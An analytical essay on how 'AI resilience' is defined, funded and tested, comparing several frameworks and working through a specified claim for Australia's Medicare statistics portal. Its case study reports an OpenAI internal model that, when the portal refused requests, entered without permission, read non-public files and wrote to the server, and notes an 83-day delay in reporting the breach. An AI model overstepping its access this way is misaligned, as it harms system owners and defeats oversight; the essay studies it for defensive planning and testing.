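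Jackson borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from Charles Perrow, who studied technologies such as nuclear plants. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and that they spread when the parts depend so closely on one another that people have no time to step in. Jackson expects AI agents to make both problems worse, because they act quickly and unpredictably inside systems that are already complex. An agent might order thousands of a part when a factory needs one. A limit on orders per hour would contain the damage, and it would work just as well if a criminal had hijacked the agent. Jackson sees it as an advantage of many resilience measures that a government can use them without knowing who or what caused an incident.

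Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually open about measures that help with one disturbance but may worsen another. Much of their list, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful in almost any future. But they put open releases of AI models and competition between developers in a separate group. These measures would help if AI remains a normal technology, because more people could use it for defence, but the same measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A reader who fears superintelligence more than Narayanan and Kapoor do can reject that group and keep the rest.

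The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that made societal resilience one of its four main parts this year, is also more specific than most (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It lists research priorities by area and what is at stake in each. On child safety, for instance, it calls for measuring how often AI-made abuse images occur and how they affect children, which gives a disturbance, a group of beneficiaries and a measure. Several of its other child safety priorities fall outside AI preparedness because they would change AI models or their training data.

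### Why job losses get separate treatment

Bengio and colleagues leave job losses out of their table of risks and measures and discuss them separately. To resist job losses, they suggest monitoring skills to identify occupations at risk and giving more people access to digital infrastructure. Unemployment insurance and training schemes run by governments with employers would absorb the shock. Reskilling would help people recover, and lifelong learning would help them adapt.

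The four steps fit jobs rather badly. Bengio and colleagues say that resistance reduces the likelihood or severity of a shock, but monitoring only warns people that one is coming. They describe recovery as restoring normal function, yet a translator who retrains as a nurse has not returned to her old work. She may be better off, but finding out would require measuring her income or satisfaction rather than counting translators.

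Other organisations also treat the economy separately. The OpenAI Foundation considers it part of AI resilience in the broad sense but runs a separate programme for it. Zaremba attributes this to the scale of the change. AISI does not include the labour market in its four priorities but lists it among the wider risks it is interested in monitoring.

This separation is sensible, since the people who design wage insurance are rarely the people who repair software. But a claim that "resilience to AI" has improved is misleading if it is based only on programmes that deal with attacks, because laid-off workers could take it to mean that they have more help. The phrase "resilience to attacks" would avoid this confusion.

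### Who is supposed to benefit

The Foundation's cyber programme gives one of the clearer answers to the question "for whom?" Zaremba notes that large companies can pay for their own defences, and expects to spend heavily on important organisations with fewer resources. This addresses the problem of rural clinics that can't use the tools available to technology companies. The answer would be clearer still if the Foundation named the organisations it meant, because a water company and a women's refuge could both qualify and need very different help.

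AISI identifies young and vulnerable people as especially likely to become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and it plans to study which groups and systems are most at risk from AI and why. AISI is right to put that question first, because it doesn't yet know who needs protection. However, its priorities are biased towards harms it thought it could track, so its programme is less likely to include people whose losses leave few records, such as freelancers who gradually lose clients.

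Gandhi and colleagues assess whole countries, so a country could score well even if one of its regions or groups would cope badly. They also suggest that AI developers could use the scores to decide how cautious to be. If a country copes well with cyberattacks, a developer might worry less about releasing a model with some hacking ability there. This reasoning accounts for harm to the country's own residents, but one of them could use the model to attack a hospital abroad. The developer would need scores for every country its users could attack, and the lowest score would matter most.

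Jackson openly ignores how benefits and costs are distributed within a country, which is a fair simplification in a paper about competition between countries. He also warns that even in his most favourable scenario, one part of the population may benefit while another bears the costs. But the simplification affects what he recommends. He wants governments to help displaced workers partly because unrest would reduce the national advantage. Judged by net benefit alone, an employer's savings can cancel out a clerk's lost wages, so workers who suffer quietly would have a weaker claim to help than workers who riot. Jackson presents national advantage as an additional reason to help them, not the only one, and a government that adopted his measure would have to remember the other reasons.

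It remains unclear who should pay for resilience. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers bear only some of the potential costs of their products and have little incentive to invest in resilience. They describe tax credits and government purchasing as ways to encourage spending, and liability and insurance as ways to shift the costs of that spending. The choice matters to a small clinic that pays no tax, because it would gain nothing from a tax credit.

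### Coping and adaptive capacity

Gandhi and colleagues distinguish a society's vulnerability from its coping capacity, which it needs immediately after a shock, and its adaptive capacity, which reduces risks over the longer term.

If all the pharmacies in a town depend on one online system for prescriptions, that dependence is a vulnerability. Paper forms and staff who know how to use them are coping capacity, because the pharmacies could switch to them within the hour. A rule that requires a second supplier by next year is adaptive capacity, but it wouldn't help a patient who needs insulin this afternoon.

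The two capacities can compete for money. Coping usually preserves the existing system, while adapting may mean replacing it. The pharmacies could spend their whole budget rehearsing with paper and have nothing left for the second supplier. Gandhi and colleagues recognise this tension and count measures that bring lasting change to a society, including new defensive uses of AI, as part of adaptive capacity.

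The categories also overlap. The framework puts hospital beds under vulnerability and medical stockpiles under coping capacity, although patients in an outbreak need both. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no real response. That would have separated the categories cleanly, but they judged it too hard to put into practice. Anyone who adds up the scores should therefore check that they haven't counted the same hospital twice.

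Both capacities describe what a society has, not how much disturbance it can take. A stockpile of a million doses is ample for an outbreak in one city but far too small for a pandemic. To judge resilience from capacity, someone has to state the size of the attack.

### Australia without a baseline

The trial on Australia shows how misleading capacity figures can be when nobody has said what level is enough. Gandhi and colleagues gathered public data and did not attempt an overall score. Many of their sources were international rankings, and a country can rank high because most others are worse. These figures come from the trial:

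| Subject | Reassuring figure | Worrying figure |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 5th in the world for capacity | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against a rich-country average of 4.6 |
| Responsible biological research | 2nd in the world | No requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale |
| Cybersecurity | Top tier of a United Nations agency's index | Only 15 percent of government bodies met required practices in 2024 |

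Both columns can be accurate, because Australia ranked second for responsible research with a score of only 50 percent. A minister deciding whether to introduce DNA screening would mainly need to know that Australia does not require it, and the ranking would not help.

Some of the indicators are also weak proxies. To estimate the number of cybersecurity professionals, Gandhi and colleagues used the number of software developers on GitHub, about 1.8 million. Most developers are not security specialists, and few would be available to a hospital during an attack. Gandhi and colleagues call their choice of indicators provisional, and the exercise was more useful for finding specific improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better government security, than for measuring resilience.

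A country can set its own baseline without data from other countries. Australia, for example, could decide that every emergency department must keep treating patients through a three-day loss of its computers, and then count how many can.

### What Microsoft's documents commit it to

Simons and colleagues turned the three categories into 16 indicators for companies. Four concern vulnerability, including how widely a company deploys agents and how much it lets them do without approval. Four concern coping, such as tools for stopping an agent and procedures for repairing the harm it does. The other eight concern adaptation, including outside testing, public reports of incidents and limits on dangerous capabilities.

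They tried the indicators on 21 public documents from Microsoft, using 306 search terms, and kept 142 relevant passages. Coverage was strongest where Microsoft's products support resilience, such as tools that give each agent an identity and limit what it may access. It was weaker where a commitment might cost the company money or limit its choices. For example, Microsoft describes risk levels for its models and applies further review and safeguards to a model at the highest level, but the documents do not rule out releasing it.

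The number of matching passages can be misleading. Fifteen passages matched the indicator for repairing errors, the fourth-highest total, but they contained no firm commitment to compensate people harmed by an agent. Microsoft mostly used "remediation" to mean fixing a security problem. Counting matches alone would have given Microsoft a good score on this indicator, the one most closely related to who bears the remaining harm.

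The findings on emergency intervention are less clear. Simons and colleagues write that the documents did not discuss it, but they also list two relevant tools, one of which checks an agent's actions as it works and can block risky ones. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft describes products that can stop an agent but makes no promise about when it would use them. The products might be enough for a customer who loses control of their own agent, but someone harmed by another company's agent would want Microsoft to promise when it would intervene.

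Public documents show what a company discloses, and it may do more or less in practice. Simons and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they chose Microsoft partly because it publishes a lot. They suggest testing whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. Until someone does that, the indicators are reasonable questions to ask a company, but they are weak evidence that one company makes society more resilient than another.

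### How long a lead lasts

Time matters most in Jackson's argument. He describes a sprint to develop advanced AI, followed by a marathon in which countries collect its benefits and pay for its accidents. In his illustration, the runner-up in the sprint has 5 percent lower accident costs than the winner and eventually overtakes it.

An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose each country gains 100 a year from AI, but the winner loses 95 of that to accidents, leaving 5. The runner-up starts five years later and loses only 90.25 a year, leaving 9.75. After eight years the winner is ahead, 40 to about 29, but after twelve it is behind, 60 to about 68. Which country had the better strategy therefore depends on the year in which they are compared.

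The result depends heavily on costs being almost as large as benefits. If accidents cost the winner only 20 a year, it gains 80 a year to the runner-up's 81, and the runner-up needs 405 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less as a source of advantage when costs are small. His argument is therefore strongest for people who already expect AI accidents to be very expensive, though others still have a reason to find out what accidents cost.

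His practical advice doesn't depend on the race. He suggests that people who let an agent manage their money keep a separate account it can't reach, so they can still pay their bills if the agent makes a mistake. He also wants local governments to check in advance whether they have the legal power to disconnect a data centre whose AI is disrupting the area, and whether anyone would know what to disconnect. Each suggestion specifies a system and a failure, and a town or household could try it next week.

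### What the money has gone to

In June Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience and would publish them soon. At the start of October, the Foundation's home page still linked to his essay as its latest news on AI resilience. The Foundation may have made the grants without announcing them there, but readers of that page couldn't see which systems or people the money was meant to protect.

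The Foundation also announced grants under programmes separate from AI resilience. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that another $50 million went to 163 local charities, arts groups and news organisations that are exploring uses of AI. These grants may do a lot of good, and better health data might even help in a pandemic, but counting them as spending on AI resilience would make the term meaningless.

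OpenAI, the company, has made a separate commitment from the Foundation's. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September, promises $1 billion in subsidised security tools, training and support to protect essential services. The system and the disturbance are fairly clear. But part of the help is access to OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI may gain customers, and a water company that depends on the tools will be exposed if OpenAI withdraws them or ends the subsidy. The Foundation's grants avoid this problem because the charities that receive them can choose any company's tools or none.

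Public money for resilience is much scarcer than private investment in AI. Bengio and colleagues report that AISI awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects to protect societal systems. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. A government with so little to spend can't afford many projects whose results nobody can judge.

Results are hard to judge. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence that most resilience measures work against AI harms, and the examples in their table come from experience with older risks. They also include a World Economic Forum survey of how prepared 409 people in 57 countries thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such a survey measures confidence, which may be highest where nobody has tested the defences. Effects also vary from place to place. A course that teaches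 pensioners in Leeds to recognise a cloned voice may not help pensioners in Lagos, who get different scams in different languages.

### Why the terms stay open

Some of this openness is justified, because researchers don't yet know which AI risks are most likely, and a plan that implied otherwise would mislead people. The safety report also had to suit an expert panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. These governments were very unlikely to agree on priorities, for example whether to protect ports or pensions first.

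Planners can also have less respectable reasons to be vague. A definite promise can fail in public, and naming the beneficiaries reveals who has been left out. Simons and colleagues warn that "societal resilience" could become an "empty buzzword", and note that technology companies have used the term to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. The term can suggest that AI's effects are inevitable and that everyone else has to adjust. A cautious scientist and a company that wants its customers to deal with the consequences can use the same words, so vagueness alone doesn't reveal the motive.

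### The case for a loose word

In 2007, Brand and Jax gave the best-known defence of using the word "resilience" loosely, although they also worried about it. They called resilience a "boundary object", a term that different groups can share even though each understands it somewhat differently. An ecologist, an engineer and a mayor might never meet if they first had to agree on a definition. Brand and Jax wanted ecologists to keep a precise meaning for their own research and use the looser one when talking with people in other fields.

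In *Is conceptual vagueness an asset?* (2012), Sebastian Strunz argued that researchers face a trade-off between vagueness and precision, and that the right balance depends on what they are doing. Vagueness can encourage creative and practical solutions, while testing a claim requires precision.

AI planning offers some support for this defence. Gandhi and colleagues required definitions good enough for measurement, and this excluded loss of control from their framework. A looser discussion can keep such a risk on the agenda until someone can define it. The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors, including competing developers, from 13 countries, and a strict definition of resilience at the start might have driven some of them away.

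People can't fund or test resilience without deciding what should be resilient, to what and for whom. If a fund for "AI resilience" has $10 million left, and a hospital wants backup computers while a trade union wants retraining, the fund's managers have to favor one system, one disturbance and one group of people. If the fund has no rules for that choice, the managers will still make it, but the applicants won't know why they lost. Testing requires similar choices. A drill can't cover all of society, so somebody has to choose a building, a date and something to switch off.

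### When a definite meaning becomes necessary

The defence holds for the first stage, when people are deciding which problems deserve attention. Newsday reported that the Foundation's original $25 billion pledge covered health research and AI resilience, "meaning ways to minimize the risks of these technologies". That definition could include almost anything, but it did little harm because nobody was choosing between applicants yet.

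Resilience needs a definite meaning when a programme is about to award grants, but each grant can define it differently. One grant might aim to keep appointment booking running at 30 rural clinics through a two-day attack, while another from the same fund might aim to keep laid-off clerks' incomes above 80 percent of their old wages for a year.

Research grants are a partial exception. A funder can support research on loss of control without first defining it, as long as the grant specifies what the researcher will deliver, such as a definition that two independent teams can apply to the same incidents with mostly the same results. AISI's plan to find out which groups are most at risk works roughly this way.

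Tests need the most precision, and the details should be settled before testing begins. If the clinics choose their measure after the drill, they can report whichever figure looks best. Zaremba's comparison with fire and electricity helps show why precision matters. Cities became safer partly through building codes and standards bodies, which depend on definite claims. Fire doors are rated in minutes and circuit breakers in amperes, so an independent inspector can check whether they work.

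The most common mistake is to keep using a vague word from the first stage in the later ones because everyone is used to it. A funder can guard against this by announcing, with the programme, a date by which it will publish the protected system, disturbance, beneficiaries and measure for every grant. If it can't yet specify one of these for a grant, it can say so and explain what it is paying to find out.

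## A specified claim worked through for a public data portal

Funders who want to specify what they are paying for can use the four steps Walker and colleagues proposed in 2002 for a region such as a farming district. The people who live and work there take part throughout. Participants first describe the region and its history, then sketch a few possible futures based on shocks they can't control, their own hopes and the available policies. Next they use simple models to look for thresholds, and finally they judge what the results mean for managing the region. The order matters because people explain what they value before anyone builds a model.

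*A modeler's guide to studying the resilience of social-technical-environmental systems* (Tamberg, Heitzig and Donges, 2020) offers a shorter checklist of four questions: resilience of what, regarding what, against what, and how? "Of what" means the whole system and its boundary. "Regarding what" means the feature that has to last, called the "sustainant". For example, a forest might be resilient regarding timber but not regarding its variety of species. "Against what" is the disturbance, and "how" covers the possible responses, including help from outside. The guide puts "for whom" on a level above the checklist, because people need it both to choose the feature and to criticise the choice.

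Separating the system from the feature is particularly useful for computer systems. A website can go down while its private files stay secure, or strangers can read those files while the site runs perfectly, as happened with an Australian government website in 2026.

### What happened to the Medicare portal

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, and a public website of Medicare statistics. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicine. When the website refused some of its requests, the model found a way in without permission. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server.

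Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics and the agent had not accessed any individual's medical data. Governments and companies have reasons to play down such events, but OpenAI's review also found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or passwords, deleted data or kept a way to get back into the system.

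The delay was more serious. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
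| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard by this date | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Albanese gave the date of the breach as 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. OpenAI was silent for 83 of the 88 days before the agency confirmed the weakness. The agency also had those 83 days to notice the intrusion itself, but the timeline shows no sign that it did.

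In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised again to members of parliament and described new internal measures, White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The government set up a taskforce and sought advice on whether to refer the case to the police. It also told departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

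In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to consider making AI developers report safety incidents within a set time. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review did not itself create a duty to report or set a date for one. A plan for the portal therefore can't yet assume that the next developer will report a breach sooner.

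### Building the claim

The national figures in the Australian trial of the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework could not show whether this one website would keep an intruder out. A claim about the website itself can address that question if its author first settles a few details. Some of these come from the public record, but the testing schedule and the limits on time and files below are invented.

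The protected system is the portal's server, its unpublished files and the staff who monitor it. The rest of the agency's network is outside the boundary, but the claim has to cover the portal's connections to it. Australia's audit office, ANAO, reports that the agency holds information on about 27.5 million Australians. An intruder who used the portal to reach those records could do far more harm than one who read only the portal's files. Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider breach.

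The function in this claim is to keep unpublished files private. The number of known breaches would be a poor performance measure, because it would have stayed at zero for 83 days after the agent got in. Two better measures are how many unpublished files an intruder reads and how long staff take to notice the intrusion.

**Disturbance and its size.** An AI agent's chance of breaking into the portal depends on its skill, time and starting access. The claim assumes the strongest model the government's testers can obtain, with its safeguards off. An ordinary chatbot would make the test too easy, because the agent in June lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The test agent has 24 hours but no password or insider help.

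PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends technical collaboration and staff exchanges with AI developers. These might help testers get access to models the public can't use.

The agency is the beneficiary because the unpublished files belong to it. Taxpayers pay for the monitoring. If staff have to close the portal, researchers and journalists lose access to statistics they need. The agency and its minister choose the limits. Patients also have an interest, but the claim leaves them out for now because the agent is not known to have read anything about them.

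The claim covers 2027 and requires a test every three months. Attackers will soon be able to download models as good at hacking as today's best public ones, so a pass in January would be weak evidence that the portal would still pass in December.

**Tolerable loss.** Tamberg and colleagues use an aquarium to explain why a recovery time isn't always enough. If the oxygen runs out and later returns to normal, the water has recovered but the fish are dead. Anyone who cares about the fish therefore also has to set a minimum oxygen level. Secrets pose the same problem, because people who read them through a flaw in the portal still know them after the flaw is fixed.

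The claim therefore limits the damage as well as the delay. The agent may read at most 20 unpublished files, and nothing that would let it into another system. Staff must notice the agent within four hours. This is a better requirement than removing it, because it may have left by then. Information Age reports that the June breach happened between about four and five in the morning. An agent could also read 20 files long before anyone looked at an alarm, so the agency would have to meet the file limit mainly by keeping few unpublished files on the server.

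**Test.** Independent testers release the agent on a copy of the portal, so that the test doesn't cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The copy triggers the same alarms for the same staff, who don't know the date of the test. The claim is false if the agent exceeds either limit on what it may read, or gets in without staff noticing in time.

The same parts can go into a template for other systems:

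> During [period], if [a disturbance of a stated size] affects [the system], [the function] will stay within [the tolerable loss] for [the beneficiaries], as checked by [the test].

For the portal, the completed claim is:

> Throughout 2027, if an AI agent spends up to 24 hours trying to enter the Medicare statistics portal, Services Australia's unpublished files will stay private. The agent uses the strongest model available to the government's testers, with its safeguards off, and has no password or inside help. The files count as private if the agent reads at most 20 of them and nothing that would let it into another system, and if staff notice any entry within four hours. An unannounced independent test on a copy of the portal will check the claim every three months.

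### Changing one term at a time

Each column after the first two changes one term of the claim and keeps the rest. The table shows which measures would still help.

| Measure | Original claim | A criminal using AI | An outage | Continuity of service | Patients as beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep unpublished files off the public server | Helps | Helps | Irrelevant | Little help | Helps if the files concern patients |
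| Notice intruders quickly | Helps | Helps | Irrelevant | Helps against tampering | Helps |
| Prompt reports from AI developers | Helps | Helps sometimes | Irrelevant | Helps | Helps |
| A second website with the published statistics | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Helps most | Irrelevant |
| New card numbers and extra account checks | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Helps after a leak |

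#### A criminal instead of an errant agent

Most of the technical measures still work after this change, because a barrier that stops an errant agent also stops a criminal's agent of equal skill. Help from the developer is less certain. OpenAI could search its records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and tell the agency what its agent had read. A criminal won't do that, and if the criminal runs a downloaded model, no company has the records. So the agency's own logs of who opened which file matter more.

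The tolerable loss may need to change too. Twenty files could be too many to lose to a criminal, who might sell or publish them, whereas OpenAI had no obvious reason to sell them.

Criminals may also target customers instead of the portal. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency blamed malicious or criminal acts for 82 notifiable data breaches in 2024–25, up from seven two years earlier. Most involved customers who gave their sign-in details to someone posing as the agency. The claim covers only attackers without a password, so even a perfect test result would not measure resilience to this kind of crime.

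More capable attackers might still choose the portal. According to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency issued more than 4,400 warnings last year, up 80 percent, and said hackers were using AI to find weaknesses faster. The number of warnings also depends on how hard the agency looks, so attacks may not have risen by the same amount.

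#### An outage instead of an intruder

If the portal's server breaks down, its unpublished files stay private because nobody can reach them. The claim is then true but useless, since the agency could satisfy it without doing anything. This suggests that the function and the disturbance shouldn't be paired in a claim.

The answer changes if the outage affects the alarm system while the portal stays online. An intruder could then read files without setting off an alarm. Staff would need a second way to spot intruders, or a rule that closes the portal whenever the alarms fail. The claim therefore has to specify which part stops working instead of just referring to "an outage."

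#### Continuity instead of confidentiality

Suppose the disturbance is again an errant agent, but the function is now to keep publishing accurate statistics. We would then measure performance by the share of time the portal is available and the number of wrong figures on it. The files the agent wrote to the server matter more than those it read, because an agent that can write files might be able to change the statistics.

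The best response to an intruder may also differ. To protect secrets, staff would probably disconnect the portal at once and keep it offline while they investigated. If that took ten days, the portal would be available for about 97.3 percent of the year. The agency could meet its confidentiality claim and still break a promise of 99 percent availability, which allows less than four days offline a year.

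A second website that holds only the published statistics would largely remove this conflict. Staff could close the damaged portal while researchers used the second site. That site would need its own server and protected copies of the figures, or the same intruder might alter both.

Tamberg and colleagues allow a claim to cover several features at once, but warn that a single score for all of them may look arbitrary. For the portal, a score that averaged privacy and availability could rise after a leak if the website had also become more reliable. Setting a separate limit for each would be clearer.

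The outage is easier to understand given this function. If both terms change, the second website is still useful, but most of the measures against intruders no longer matter.

#### Patients instead of the agency

The breach was a failure for the agency because an outsider read its unpublished files, but it did no known harm to patients. Marles could therefore reasonably describe the impact as minor while Albanese called the situation unacceptable.

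A claim made for patients would count the people whose information leaked rather than the number of files, and the tolerable number would probably be zero. Statistics can also reveal personal information. If an unpublished table shows that one person in a small town had a rare treatment, a neighbour might work out who it was. A patient might care very much about that table but not about 20 files of program settings.

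Recovery also takes longer for patients. Services Australia's *How you can protect your personal information after a data breach* says that a card with a new Medicare card number will arrive in three to four weeks. After breaches at other organisations, Services Australia compares records to find customers at risk of identity theft and adds security to their accounts. These measures can stop a thief from using a stolen number, but they start only once somebody knows about the leak. If the agent had taken card numbers in June, patients could have gone 97 days without knowing they needed new ones.

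Changing the beneficiaries to patients also casts doubt on whether the portal is the right system to test. Patients mostly need the agency to protect their records and accounts, which lie outside the portal. If the agency had money for only one test, patients would probably gain more from testing how easily a fraudster can take over an account.

### What exercises and stress tests can show

One easy exercise in planning for another late-night warning is to send a harmless test message to the agency's tip-off inbox and time the reply. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and staff first saw it nearly 36 hours later, during a daily check. A test message could have revealed that delay beforehand. But because this exercise starts with a warning, it can't test whether staff would notice an intruder without one, which they hadn't done in the 83 days before OpenAI wrote.

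The quarterly test in the claim does start with the intruder. One failed test would show that the claim is false. A pass is harder to interpret, because an agent with a 30 percent chance of breaking the limits in each test would still fail to break them four times in a row about 24 percent of the time. An agency that passes all four tests in a year might just have been lucky.

Testers can repeat the automated part much more often. If an agent fails in 59 independent attempts, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its chance of success is below 5 percent. This would cost about $5,000 at $85 an attempt, AISI's estimate for closed models on a simulated network. But 59 attempts by one model are not fully independent, because the model may overlook the same weakness every time. Testers would learn more by using several models. They can't surprise the same staff 59 times, so they will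 still have less evidence about people than about software.

A stress test goes further by making the disturbance larger until the system fails. Tamberg and colleagues suggest a measure that would suit this, though they leave its development to later work:

p = f(x, θ, σ, T)

Here p is the probability that a system returns to an acceptable level in time. It depends on the system's current state (x), the acceptable level (θ), the strength of the disturbance (σ) and the time allowed for recovery (T). For the portal, x might include how many security updates are overdue, σ could be the number of hours the agent has, and T could be the four hours staff have to notice it. The limit of 20 files would be θ, but the number of files read can't come back down, so for that part of the claim p is the probability of staying within the limit.

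Suppose the agent stays within the limits in all 60 attempts when it has eight hours, in 57 when it has 24 hours, and in only 30 when it has 72. These invented results would disprove the claim, which allows no failures at 24 hours. They would also show that the portal is much less safe against a patient attacker, which a single pass-or-fail result would not show. The agency could then look for whatever the agent finds on the second and third days.

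Every result depends on how well the test matches the real system. A copy of the portal may lack a forgotten old connection, and such connections are often the weak points. The results also apply only to the models that testers used, so a much stronger model would require new tests. Testing can't establish that 20 files is the right limit, because that depends on what the files contain and who would be harmed if they leaked.

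A more basic problem is that people design exercises around events they can imagine. PM&C found that the government's incident procedures were well designed and tested for malicious attacks, but were not built to recognise or handle a novel incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. More rehearsals of an ordinary criminal attack would probably not have helped much.

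An exercise can include some of that uncertainty. Its organisers could give staff only the facts they would have on the first day, such as an odd email and unfamiliar files on a server. Staff would then practise responding to the effects before they know whether the cause was a criminal, an errant agent or a colleague's mistake. The organisers would time how long staff took to secure the portal and how long the news took to reach someone with the authority to call the developer. In September, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.
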